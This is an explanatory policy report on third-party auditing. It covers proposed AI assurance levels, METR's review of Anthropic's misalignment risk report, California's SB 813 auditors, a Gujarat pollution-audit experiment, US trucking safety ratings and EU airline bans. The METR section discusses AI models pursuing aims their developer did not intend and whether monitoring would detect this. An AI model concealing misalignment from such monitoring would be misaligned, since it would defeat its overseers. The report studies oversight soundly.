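Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, now leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI companies. In January, Brundage (2026) and many co-authors proposed four "AI assurance levels", AAL-1 to AAL-4. The levels describe how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves, so a company could pass an audit at AAL-1 and fail a deeper one.

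- **AAL-1.** The auditor examines particular AI systems for a limited time, with limited access to non-public information. This resembles the outside testing that leading developers already arrange. The auditor can report what the tests found but has to take much of the company's account on trust.
- **AAL-2.** The auditor also looks at how the company is run, using more internal documents and conversations with staff, and can check more of the company's claims against evidence.
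- **AAL-3.** Access is deeper and lasts longer, so the auditor relies less on what the company chooses to show and can be more confident that it has hidden nothing important.
- **AAL-4.** Verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Rival governments could rely on it in a treaty.

Brundage and his co-authors want AAL-1 to become the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 the near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The upper levels need methods that do not yet exist.

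The scale would fix a weakness of pass-fail schemes, in which a pass after a two-week test looks the same as a pass after a year inside the company. It would not define what a company has to do to pass, so an auditor would still need a standard, such as the federal hazard levels. Some of the co-authors' employers might gain from compulsory audits, including SaferAI and UL Solutions, which sells product testing and certification.

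### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

The most informative outside review so far is METR's, published in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report on high-stakes settings and saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

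METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training, so the finding becomes less reassuring as models improve.

METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk had there been one. A little arithmetic shows why this matters so much. Suppose a reader starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that the developer's methods would produce a reassuring report for 95 per cent of safe models. If they would also reassure for 80 per cent of misaligned ones, the reader's suspicion after a reassuring report should be

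(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 8.6 per cent

so the report has hardly told the reader anything. If the methods would wrongly reassure in only 10 per cent of such cases, the suspicion would fall to 1.2 per cent. (The percentages are invented.)

The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the best argument for giving auditors confidential access, because even a careful reader of the public report would have been too optimistic. With access, METR could find gaps in Anthropic's evidence, but it still had no better method of its own for ruling out misalignment, and a state licence would not have given it one.

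### California's approved auditors

California's Senate Bill 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a category of "independent verification organizations", private auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and approval criteria (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants will propose their own tests and methods. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending auditors for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements or poor computer security.

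The company under assessment may pay the auditor, at "reasonable market rates". The payment cannot depend on the result.

Companies gain little by hiring an auditor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's check of the system against a recognised standard is relevant to the case but does not decide it. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version of the bill in which certification created a legal presumption that could protect a developer from liability. By January 2026 the bill instead centred on a new state commission on AI standards, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813* (2026). The same analysis names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. The June draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in *SB 813* (2026) still included the commission, but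 the law does not.

The remaining scheme is close to a pass-fail rating of auditors, and a developer that never hires one is unrated. Auditors must report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but the law does not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings about a developer.

California Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered officials to speed up SB 813 and a companion law that creates a public register of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). On 18 November a panel of four experts he appointed recommended making independent testing compulsory. The panel also wants the state to license auditors, to be able to revoke their licences, and to consider assigning auditors to companies itself, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,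 Anthropic releases* (2026). These are only recommendations, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license verifiers, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Congress' own auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the AI industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Trahan, who wrote the bill with Jay Obernolte, is now rewriting it. He has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. It would require regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Illinois has already gone further than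 California by requiring yearly audits from 2028.

### Who pays the auditor

The main objection to all such schemes is that auditors go easy on the companies that pay them. SB 813 bans payment by results but does not stop a company from changing auditors after a bad report.

The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Polluting plants there had to commission yearly audits of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants and left about half under the old system. For the other 233 they changed several things at once:

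- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, the audits were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but back-checks found that 59 per cent did. At least 52 of every 100 plants were therefore over the limit but reported as within it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

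Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The biggest cuts came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk from an honest report because the regulator could close them.

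Anyone who wants to copy the experiment can't tell how much of the improvement came from the central fund and how much from the back-checks, because the researchers tested the changes together.

### A market with few auditors and few clients

A state could easily copy central payment for AI by charging each large developer a fee and paying the auditors from the proceeds, much as New York plans to fund its new office. The need is also greater than it was in Gujarat, because AI auditors would have fewer clients and depend more on each one. Losing one of two equal clients would halve an auditor's income, compared with a 2 per cent loss for an auditor with 50.

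Random assignment is harder because it needs several interchangeable auditors. Suppose only three organisations can audit a frontier developer, and the developer already buys private testing from one of them, which rules that one out. If the developer hires a second for another project, only one is left to assign. A state that assigned auditors would therefore have to restrict their other work for developers, which testers such as Gray Swan might not want to give up.

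AI companies can reward or punish auditors through access to their models as well as through money. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, only free access to models and computing credits. Even so, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. A central fund would not reduce this pressure, but a legal right of access would, because a company could no longer shut out an auditor it disliked. METR's blunt review of Anthropic shows that an auditor can resist the pressure, but Anthropic invited the scrutiny, and reviewers may find it harder to be blunt with a company that agreed reluctantly.

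Back-checks would only partly work for AI audits. Factory chimney emissions are measured in milligrams per cubic metre, and a second visitor with the same instrument should get about the same number. But two honest experts can disagree about whether a developer's monitoring is adequate, just as SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute disagreed about whether Meta or Google DeepMind has the better framework. A second team could still repeat the auditor's tests, or check that the auditor described the logs and internal records accurately. With so few developers, the state could check every audit this way instead of a sample. Each check would give a second group of outsiders access to the company's secrets.

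Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant. An accurate report on an AI developer may have no effect if no official can act on it, and SB 813 alone does not require any official to do so.

### Cost, secrecy, expertise and speed

Supporters of private auditors argue that companies now assess the safety of their own products. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares independent verification to a crash test, with the government setting the level of acceptable risk and private bodies checking the products. But the US government runs crash tests itself, as the Associated Press points out in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an article about how differently the government treats AI. This makes the comparison weaker support for private auditors than it seems.

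That article also shows the risks of relying on government examiners. The federal centre that tests AI models gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the news agency that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Publicly funded examiners don't need to please developers, but they may still face pressure from a president who favours self-regulation.

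The cost of embedded examiners would be large for such an agency but small for the industry. Ten examiners at each of five companies, at an assumed $300,000 a year each, would cost $15 million a year, one and a half times the centre's budget. Split equally, that is $3 million per company. Anthropic's draft bill would apply to certain developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and $3 million is 0.3 per cent of research spending for a company at that threshold. The California panel would add a surcharge to the fees that companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service. This seems a poor choice of tax because it raises the price of audits, which the panel wants companies to buy, though that would matter less if audits were compulsory.

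Someone has to audit the security details that developers can't publish, but every person with access is another possible leak. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that private testers lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. Capacity is the harder problem, since clearances are a matter of paperwork and time, and the government struggles with capacity too.

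The sceptics have the stronger case on expertise for now. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation, Khan (2026) argues that the audit methods and certified assessors do not exist yet and will take years to develop. If lawmakers make audits compulsory before then, developers may collect certificates from people who cannot judge them. But waiting would also slow the growth of expertise, because auditors learn by auditing and few will train for a job with no customers. In the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of AVERI, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, adds that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. A sensible compromise would be to require audits at AAL-1 now and to state plainly on each report how little that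 level can establish.

Developers usually complain about delay. Gottheimer's bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30 more, and would let the company go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That protects developers from a slow agency, but an understaffed reviewer would let models through by default. Embedded examiners could avoid much of the delay by working while the company trains the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports evaluators with "employee-like access". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his proposals also include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor.

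## American trucking companies: three ratings and a mostly unrated industry

The AI schemes described so far deal with a few dozen companies at most. The US truck regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), oversees more than 800,000 active truck and bus companies, according to a budget request by FMCSA (2025). It rates companies satisfactory, conditional or unsatisfactory by a detailed, public method, but the method takes so much work that about 94 per cent of them have no rating.

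### How a review becomes a rating

Investigators carry out a compliance review at the company's premises or examine its records through a secure website. They sort what they find into six factors, which the Federal Register notice of 2023 sets out:

| Factor | What it covers |
|---|---|
| General | Insurance and accident records |
| Driver | Licences, qualifications, drug and alcohol testing |
| Operational | Driving and working hours |
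| Vehicle | Condition, inspection and repair |
| Hazardous materials | Handling and transport of dangerous goods |
| Accident | Crashes per million miles |

A company gets points for breaking two kinds of rule. "Acute" regulations are so serious that a company must correct any breach immediately, however well it is run otherwise, and each breach adds one point. "Critical" regulations concern management systems, and a company gets points only for a pattern of violations, meaning more than one violation and in at least 10 per cent of the records the investigator sampled. Each pattern adds one point, or two if it involves the hours-of-service rules, which limit drivers' working hours.

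One point makes a factor conditional and two make it unsatisfactory. For vehicles and accidents, the agency also uses roadside inspection and crash data. It then combines the factors:

| Unsatisfactory factors | Conditional factors | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 or fewer | Satisfactory |
| 0 | More than 2 | Conditional |
| 1 | 2 or fewer | Conditional |
| 1 | More than 2 | Unsatisfactory |
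| 2 or more | Any number | Unsatisfactory |

Suppose an investigator samples 100 daily records and finds that 10 of them break the same critical rule on working hours. This counts as a pattern, so the company gets two points and its operational factor is rated unsatisfactory. If no more than two other factors are conditional, the company's overall rating is conditional and it can keep its trucks running. If three were conditional, the overall rating would be unsatisfactory and the company would have to stop operating its trucks. If the investigator had found only nine bad records, they would not have counted as a pattern and the company would have received no points for them.

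The rating depends on how points are spread across the factors, not just on their total. A company with two points in each of two factors is unsatisfactory, while one with a single point in each of five factors is only conditional, even though it has more points overall. Points beyond the second in any factor make no difference, so a company that breaks every rule on working hours can still be rated conditional if the rest of its operation is in order. A company can have an acute violation in each of two factors and still be rated satisfactory.

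A comprehensive review covers every factor and can lead to any of the three ratings. A focused review covers only some factors and can lead to a conditional rating, an unsatisfactory rating or no rating, so an unrated company that does well in one stays unrated.

### After a bad rating

A satisfactory rating takes effect immediately, but a worse one is only a proposal at first. Under eCFR's *Safety Fitness Procedures*, it becomes final 45 or 60 days after the notice date, depending on what the company carries. If a notice of an unsatisfactory rating is dated 1 March, a bus company has to stop operating on 16 April and an ordinary freight company on 1 May. The agency can give the freight company until 30 June if the company is making a good-faith effort to improve.

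A company that thinks the agency made a mistake should ask for a review of the rating within 15 days, so that it gets an answer before the ban begins. It can also ask for a better rating at any time by showing that it has corrected the problems. The agency can decide that request from the company's documents, without a second visit.

Once an unsatisfactory rating is final, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) orders the company to stop operating and revokes its operating authority, and federal agencies may not hire the company. A company with a conditional rating need only correct the listed violations. In fiscal 2024 FMCSA issued 2,133 conditional ratings and shut down 512 companies as unsatisfactory or unfit, according to its *Motor Carrier Safety Progress Report* (2025). The shutdowns amounted to about 4 per cent of its investigations.

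The agency stops far more companies through the safety audit that new companies get in their first year (or first 120 days for a bus company). It completed 54,000 of these audits in fiscal 2024, and 91 per cent of the companies passed. It also issued 34,969 orders to stop work, 68 times as many as it issued for unsatisfactory ratings. At that pass rate, fewer than 5,000 companies failed the audit, so most of the orders must have gone to companies that refused the audit or never answered.

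This is in effect a pass-fail scheme for new companies. It reaches many more companies than the ratings do, but a company that passes is still unrated. Critics would prefer a test before the trucks start running. FreightWaves' *The Safety Audit Comes After the Trucks Are Already Rolling* reports that the agency first asked for comments on an entrance exam in 2009 and planned to take the next step in November 2026.

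### How many companies have a rating

In fiscal 2019, the last year before the pandemic, the agency and the states carried out 11,671 reviews among more than 567,000 active companies. The reviews produced 4,849 ratings (2,701 satisfactory, 1,842 conditional and 306 unsatisfactory), so under 1 per cent of the companies received a rating that year.

FMCSA's *2024 Pocket Guide to Large Truck and Bus Statistics* (2025) gives the latest official count of companies without a rating, from January 2024. The table compares it with a count of unrated interstate freight companies from two years earlier, reported in FreightWaves' *Feds told to start rating ‘unrated’ trucking companies for safety*.

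| Date and group | Companies | Unrated | Share unrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022, interstate freight | 690,091 | 646,777 | 93.7% |
| January 2024, interstate freight | 710,646 | 670,299 | 94.3% |
| January 2024, interstate passenger | 9,567 | 7,030 | 73.5% |
| January 2024, hazardous materials within one state | 41,468 | 39,229 | 94.6% |
| January 2024, all | 761,681 | 716,558 | 94.1% |

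The number of freight companies with a rating fell from 43,314 to 40,347 in those two years, while the industry grew.

Even the 6 per cent figure overstates how many companies have a recent rating, because ratings never expire. At the 2019 rate, issuing the 45,123 ratings in force in January 2024 would take about nine years. If ratings lasted only three years, the coverage formula implies that under 2 per cent of companies could have a rating at any one time. The Truckload Carriers Association (2026), a trade group, complains that the agency still relies on "stale ratings" even though it has much more recent inspection data.

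Bus companies are investigated more often, presumably because one bus crash can injure dozens of people. In 2023 there were about nine investigations for every 100 passenger companies, compared with fewer than two for every 100 companies overall.

Size makes a similar difference. Companies with more than 100 vehicles had about eight investigations per 100 companies in 2023, while those with 1 to 100 vehicles had 1.5. More than half of all companies have a single truck, and these companies together own about 8 per cent of the vehicles. If the agency counted trucks instead of companies, its coverage would probably look much better, but the guide does not give that figure.

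Ratings were already becoming rarer before the pandemic. The Federal Highway Administration's *Freight Facts and Figures 2013* (2013) shows 7,436 ratings in 2012, about 50% more than in 2019. An unrated company can get a satisfactory rating only from a comprehensive investigation. The number of comprehensive investigations done on site fell from 5,359 in 2019 to 4,084 in 2023, while investigators did more of their work remotely.

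The agency also focuses its reviews on companies with bad safety scores. According to the magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, a company with good scores will not get a review, so good companies tend to stay unrated. About 44 per cent of the 2019 ratings were conditional or unsatisfactory, but because of this selection the figure is a poor guide to the industry as a whole. Van Steenburg, an agency official, told the magazine that "we need to get more carriers with ratings", but asked how the agency could do that.

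### Staff, money and the drop in 2025

Hiring enough investigators would be very expensive. In December 2025 the agency sent more than 300 investigators on a single operation, according to FMCSA (2026). If 300 investigators did all 7,326 federal investigations in fiscal 2024, each did about two a month. At that pace, investigating every company once every three years would take more than 10,000 investigators.

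The agency has been planning for fewer staff. FMCSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission* (2024) asked for $964.55 million and 1,384 full-time staff. The 2026 request was for $926.6 million and 1,118 staff, which is 4 per cent less money and 19 per cent fewer people. Both years also had $134.5 million from an earlier infrastructure law. The 2026 request works out at about $1,160 per active company for all of the agency's work, not just ratings.

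States do much of that work, with the help of federal grants. They carried out 39 per cent of investigations in fiscal 2024 and about 97 per cent of roadside inspections in 2023. States that take the grants must also enforce the agency's orders to stop unfit companies.

Trucking companies and brokers pay yearly registration fees to the states. FMCSA's *Fees for the Unified Carrier Registration Plan and Agreement* (2026) proposes to change those fees. Unrated companies pay them too, so paying does not get a company a rating.

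*FMCSA safety ratings fall off a cliff* (Dills, 2026) reports that about 4,000 investigations a year typically ended in a final rating until the number fell sharply in 2025, after the Trump administration took office. At 4,000 a year, Dills calculates, rating the more than one million for-hire companies in FMCSA's register would take 268 years.

The agency told Dills that ratings are only one part of its enforcement work. It had been pursuing "chameleon carriers", companies that reopen under a new name to escape their records, as well as companies without a valid address. It had also been cleaning up its lists of driver-training schools and of the electronic devices that record working hours. In the December operation, the agency sent the 300 investigators to about 1,500 training schools, and it removed more than 6,800 schools from its register over the year.

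This explanation is plausible, because an investigator at a training school can't also be reviewing a trucking company. But an operation in December can't explain a fall earlier in the year. The agency issued 975 conditional ratings in the six months to March 2025, about 9 per cent below the previous year's pace, so most of the fall probably came later. In August 2026 an FMCSA data page showed 11,257 investigations of companies. If that is a yearly total, investigators carried out almost as many investigations as usual, but fewer ended in a rating.

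### The automated system that may not rate anyone

The agency has far more information about companies than its ratings suggest. Officials inspect trucks and buses at the roadside about three million times a year, and the results go into an automated Safety Measurement System. It sorts the last 24 months of violations and crashes into seven categories:

- unsafe driving
- crashes
- working hours
- vehicle maintenance
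- drugs and alcohol
- hazardous materials
- driver fitness

Every month the system calculates a measure for each category and uses it to work out a percentile, which helps the agency choose which companies to investigate. A company above a set percentile goes on "alert", but it may get only a warning letter. The agency sent about 23,000 warning letters in 2023, almost twice the number of investigations.

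The FAST Act of 2015 prevents the agency from publishing these results as ratings. The agency may not use the percentiles or alerts to decide whether a company is fit until the transportation department's inspector general has certified five things about the system. The inspector general had not done so when the agency published its 2023 consultation. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, had recommended using the system's scores in ratings.

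The ban covers only comparisons between companies, so the agency could still use the underlying measures, which are based solely on a company's own record.

The same law led the agency to remove much of its information on freight companies from its public website, Heavy Duty Trucking reported at the time. Some of it has since returned, but in 2026 FMCSA's page for one company, *Fremont Contract Carriers Inc*, still marked the crash and hazardous-materials categories as not public.

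### Why small fleets are hard to measure

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the system scores companies that have too little data for a fair comparison. According to Safety+Health, the office recommended scoring only the companies with the most relevant records. This would make the scores more reliable but leave more companies without one.

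A small trucking company produces little safety data. Federal figures for 2023 list about 3.0 million inspections and 5.4 million registered vehicles, which works out to an average of about 1.1 inspections per vehicle every two years. There were about 175,000 crashes involving large trucks or buses that year, or roughly one for every 31 vehicles. The next table uses that crash rate to compare a company of average risk with one twice as dangerous.

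| | Average risk | Twice the average |
|---|---|---|
| One truck: chance of no crash in two years | 94% | 88% |
| 100 trucks: expected crashes in two years | 6 | 13 |

Two years of records could show a real difference between the large fleets, but hardly ever between the two single-truck companies, because both would probably have a clean record. A designer of the system told David Owen, who leads the National Association of Small Trucking Companies, that the smallest fleets "just aren't having enough accidents for us to effectively measure."

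A better statistical model cannot do much about this. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, judged the structure of the Safety Measurement System reasonable but recommended trying item response theory. This method estimates a hidden quality from many results, much as an exam estimates ability from answers to individual questions. It was the basis of the elaborate model that the agency built and then rejected. That model mostly picked out small companies with few inspections and little time on the road. When the agency added the existing system's minimum data requirements, the new model produced similar results to the old one but took four weeks to run instead of two days.

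Small companies therefore need compliance reviews, which can find faults before any crash, more than large ones do. But they are much less likely to get one.

### Attempts at reform

In January 2016, the agency proposed a single "unfit" finding to get around its shortage of investigators. At the time, it could investigate only 15,000 companies a year, and fewer than half of those received a rating, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *FMCSA Proposes New Rule for Determining Safety Fitness of Motor Carriers* (2016).

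Under the plan, a company could fail on inspection data only if it had at least 11 inspections with violations in one category within 24 months. At the average inspection rate, a company would need about ten trucks to reach 11 inspections, even if every inspection found a violation in the same category. A dangerous company with one truck would almost never reach the minimum.

The agency expected to find fewer than 300 companies a year unfit based on inspection data alone. These companies had crash rates almost four times the national average, so the method seemed good at finding some very dangerous companies.

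Safety groups and state police mostly supported the proposal, while trucking companies of all sizes opposed it. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, a coalition of trucking groups argued that the agency was ignoring the FAST Act by proposing to use current inspection data. The agency withdrew the proposal in March 2017 to wait for the National Academies' review.

It started again in August 2023 with a list of 12 questions, including how many ratings there should be, whether speeding and texting should count for more, and whether companies should get credit for using safety technology. It received 184 comments and held public meetings in 2024.

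The federal agenda for 2026 then gave November as the date for a formal proposal. Overdrive's *Broker transparency, AEBs, EPA emissions* says the proposal is meant to provide better ways to identify unfit companies and remove them from the roads. In late October, Land Line's *Flurry of rules from FMCSA headed your way?* (2026) still listed the proposal for November, along with several other rules whose July and August dates had already passed. The agency does not appear to have published it by early December.

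### One, two, three or five levels

Most groups that answered the 2023 consultation wanted a simpler and clearer system but disagreed about how many ratings it should have. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance supported the agency's earlier idea of a single "unfit" finding. This would suit a regulator whose main job is to remove dangerous companies, but customers could not use it to recognise a company that had done well.

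The Transportation Intermediaries Association represents freight brokers, who match customers' goods with trucking companies. It wants safety ratings to have two outcomes, fit and unfit, which it compares to green and red lights. The National Industrial Transportation League, a group of businesses that ship goods, agrees. Both groups' members choose trucking companies every day and want the government to tell them which ones they can use.

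Three groups of trucking companies want to keep all three ratings. One of them, the National Private Truck Council, argues that without the conditional rating, companies that now have it would have to stop work until the agency found time to review them again. In January 2024, 11,618 companies were rated conditional and 1,015 unsatisfactory, so treating every conditional company as unfit would multiply the number of unfit companies by about 12. Treating the conditional companies as fit would hide the problems investigators had found.

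Tesla, which makes electric trucks, suggested five numbered levels because people may confuse "unsatisfactory" with "conditional". The levels would run from 1 for "conditional" to 5 for a company that must stop operating. More levels might help the agency separate minor failings from serious ones, but reviewers would have to justify finer distinctions and companies could dispute more of them.

A bigger problem with the brokers' plan is what to do with companies that nobody has reviewed. If the agency called them all fit, a fit rating would mean almost nothing, and if it called them unfit, more than 700,000 companies would have to stop operating. The brokers want every company to get a rating, but this would take either thousands more investigators or heavy use of data that small companies do not produce. Until the agency solves this problem, changing the number of ratings will make little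 difference to most of the industry.

The case for keeping three ratings is strongest while reviews are this rare. A conditional rating lets the agency record a problem without closing the company, when it may not be able to return for years to check on repairs.

### What being unrated costs a company

An unrated company can legally operate, but it may find it harder to get work. In 2023, brokers and shippers treated unrated companies differently from rated ones, according to Lane Kidd of the Trucking Alliance, a group of nine large trucking companies. Kidd called a system that rates less than 10 per cent of companies "unacceptable". His members have an interest in this, because large companies are more likely to have been investigated.

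A Supreme Court ruling in 2026 made the problem more urgent. Victims of a truck crash may sue the broker for negligent hiring, which means failing to take reasonable care in choosing the trucking company. Dills reports that the ruling removed a key defence brokers had used against these suits in state courts. Brokers now have more reason to consider whether they could defend their choice to a jury.

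A broker sued over a crash can cite the trucking company's satisfactory rating in its defense, but it has no official rating to cite if the company is unrated. Suppose, using invented figures, that one load in a million ends in a crash and a $10 million claim against the broker. If the broker would lose half of those cases with an unrated company and a fifth with a satisfactory one, its expected cost is $5 a load with the unrated company and $2 with the satisfactory one. An unrated company could offset that difference, on average, by charging $3 less per load. But a small broker could not survive a $10 million loss, so it might refuse unrated companies altogether.

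Some brokers have already become more selective since the decision. C.H. Robinson, a large broker, was "trimming" its list of trucking companies, and it locked an independent trucker, Ernesto Charbonier, out of its internal load board. Small companies fear that brokers will rely more on private firms that turn public data into safety scores. The law bars the agency from using its own percentiles as ratings, but brokers can draw their own conclusions from inspection records.

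Since small trucking companies sued over its alert symbols, the Safety Measurement System's website has carried a warning not to judge a company's overall safety from the data alone. Owen told Congress that many brokers and shippers do so anyway and wrongly reject safe companies. He estimated that at least 40 per cent of his association's more than 10,000 members had never been rated, and he urged Congress to make the agency issue ratings quickly and on a large scale.

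Jennifer Mead, who runs the brokerage S2 International, accepts that brokers have a duty to choose good companies but thinks they should be able to rely on the government for much of the information they need. Lewie Pugh of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, would put more effort into checking companies before they enter the industry. That would make an unrated company a safer choice, but brokers still would not know how the company had behaved since it was checked.

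A careful small company can do little to get a rating. The federal rules give three reasons for a compliance review: a request to change an existing rating, possible violations, and complaints or other evidence of violations. The list does not include a request from an unrated company for its first rating. Investigators therefore have no reason to review a company with a clean record, while one with bad inspections may get a review, correct its faults and end up with a satisfactory rating.

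## Foreign airlines in Europe: one permission for all and a public list of bans

Every airline based outside the European Union (EU) needs a third-country operator authorisation from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) before it can fly there commercially. The EU also publishes a list of airlines it has banned. Together, the authorisation and the list form a pass-fail scheme that covers, at least on paper, every foreign airline in the market, whereas an American trucking company can haul goods for years without being rated.

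The EU gets this coverage by making the assessment a condition of entry. If EASA falls behind, the airline has to wait, so it has good reason to apply early and answer questions quickly. EASA also has fewer airlines to assess, because those that never fly to Europe don't need to apply.

### How an airline gets permission

Each EU country used to do its own assessments of foreign airlines. EASA issued the first 22 EU-wide authorisations in July 2015, and the European Commission expected all non-EU airlines flying to the EU to hold one by November 2016. Countries still grant operating permits, which cover commercial rights, but only to airlines with a valid EASA authorisation.

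An airline starts by sending in a form. If it is eligible, it completes an online questionnaire and uploads operational documents. EASA then decides whether to look more closely. The airline must meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. To ensure equal treatment, EASA does not enforce a standard if one of its own member countries has formally departed from it.

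EASA assesses an airline more thoroughly when it has less trust in the airline's safety record or in the data available about the airline and its home country. According to Aviation Week's *EASA Sees No Need To Revamp Third Country Operator Process*, about 80 per cent of applicants get approval after a desk review of their documents, about 15 per cent need further assessment, and about 5 per cent have to resolve EASA's concerns in person. Airlines trying to get off the banned list always face an in-person audit. A desk review takes up to 30 days once the application is complete, but a deeper assessment can take months, especially if the airline has to correct problems first.

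When Aviation Week reported these figures, EASA had processed about 1,200 applications and applying was still free (fees began in 2026). At those proportions, about 960 airlines would have needed only a desk review and about 60 a meeting or audit. The number of airlines authorised today could be above or below 1,200, because some applicants fail and some airlines close, but more have applied since.

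An authorisation has no expiry date, but EASA keeps checking the airlines that hold one. Its fresh evidence comes mainly from ramp inspections, in which officials examine foreign aircraft parked at European airports. Bad results can lead to a review and, in rare cases, a suspension. This makes an old authorisation more meaningful than an old truck rating, though inspectors have few chances to find problems at an airline that seldom flies to Europe.

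According to OPSGROUP's *Ops to Europe* (2025), private flights and one-off commercial flights in the urgent public interest need no authorisation. An airline that makes such a one-off flight must notify EASA and then apply for a full authorisation within 14 days.

### The Air Safety List

The European Commission decides which airlines to ban, on the advice of a committee of aviation safety experts from the member countries. The committee normally meets two or three times a year, and the Commission has special procedures for emergencies. The experts consider EASA's assessments, ramp inspections, ICAO audits and information from other governments. Before a decision, an airline can read the evidence, reply in writing and speak at a hearing.

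The latest update, in June 2026, left 154 airlines on the list, and KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026) gave the same total in November. The Commission's announcement, reposted in Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), breaks it down:

| Reason for the ban | Airlines |
|---|---|
| Inadequate oversight by the regulators of 16 countries | 126 |
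| Serious safety deficiencies, Russian airlines | 22 |
| Serious safety deficiencies, airlines from other countries | 6 |

Two more, Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo, may fly to the EU only with certain types of aircraft.

The number of banned airlines is probably higher than 154. A country ban covers every airline that the country's regulator certifies, but the total includes only those the Commission names. Liberia and Sierra Leone are under country bans, but the list names no airline from either, so they add nothing to the 126.

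The total is also a poor measure of the danger to people flying to Europe. Tanzania accounts for 34 of the names, including several balloon operators and a skydiving company. Delpero (2026), in *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why*, explains that the Commission can list airlines that do not serve the EU to warn people who might use them elsewhere.

The argument for banning all of a country's airlines is that an airline's certificate is only as reliable as the regulator that issued it. If the regulator has too few qualified inspectors, nobody has reliably checked whether pilots are trained or aircraft maintained. For example, the Commission banned Tanzania's national carrier, Air Tanzania, in December 2024 and extended the ban to all Tanzanian airlines in June 2025, after assessing the regulator. TanzaniaInvest's *EU Ban on 34 Tanzania Airlines Remains in Place* points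 out that an airline under such a ban has not necessarily failed an assessment of its own.

A well-run airline can therefore lose access because of its government's failings, but the Commission exempts two Angolan airlines, TAAG and Heli Malongo, from Angola's ban. It may also let a banned airline sell flights to Europe using aircraft and crews leased from an airline that is not banned.

### How Air Express Algeria got onto the list

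Air Express Algeria, which flies small propeller planes and business jets, applied for an authorisation on 2 June 2025. According to the European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1317 de la Comisión* (2026), the regulation that updated the list, EASA found no verifiable evidence that the airline had a training programme for its flight crews and rejected the application in December, with eight other problems still unresolved.

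At a hearing in May 2026, the airline accepted all of EASA's findings but could not show that every pilot it used was fully qualified. Algeria's regulator told the committee that the airline had fixed everything except a missing compliance department, which would be ready in September. The airline contradicted this, saying its corrections would take until the end of the year. The Commission banned the airline on 8 June, about a year after it applied.

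The airline had also flown several medical evacuations into the EU without an authorisation, wrongly treating them as private flights. Control at the border therefore depends on someone noticing that a flight is commercial.

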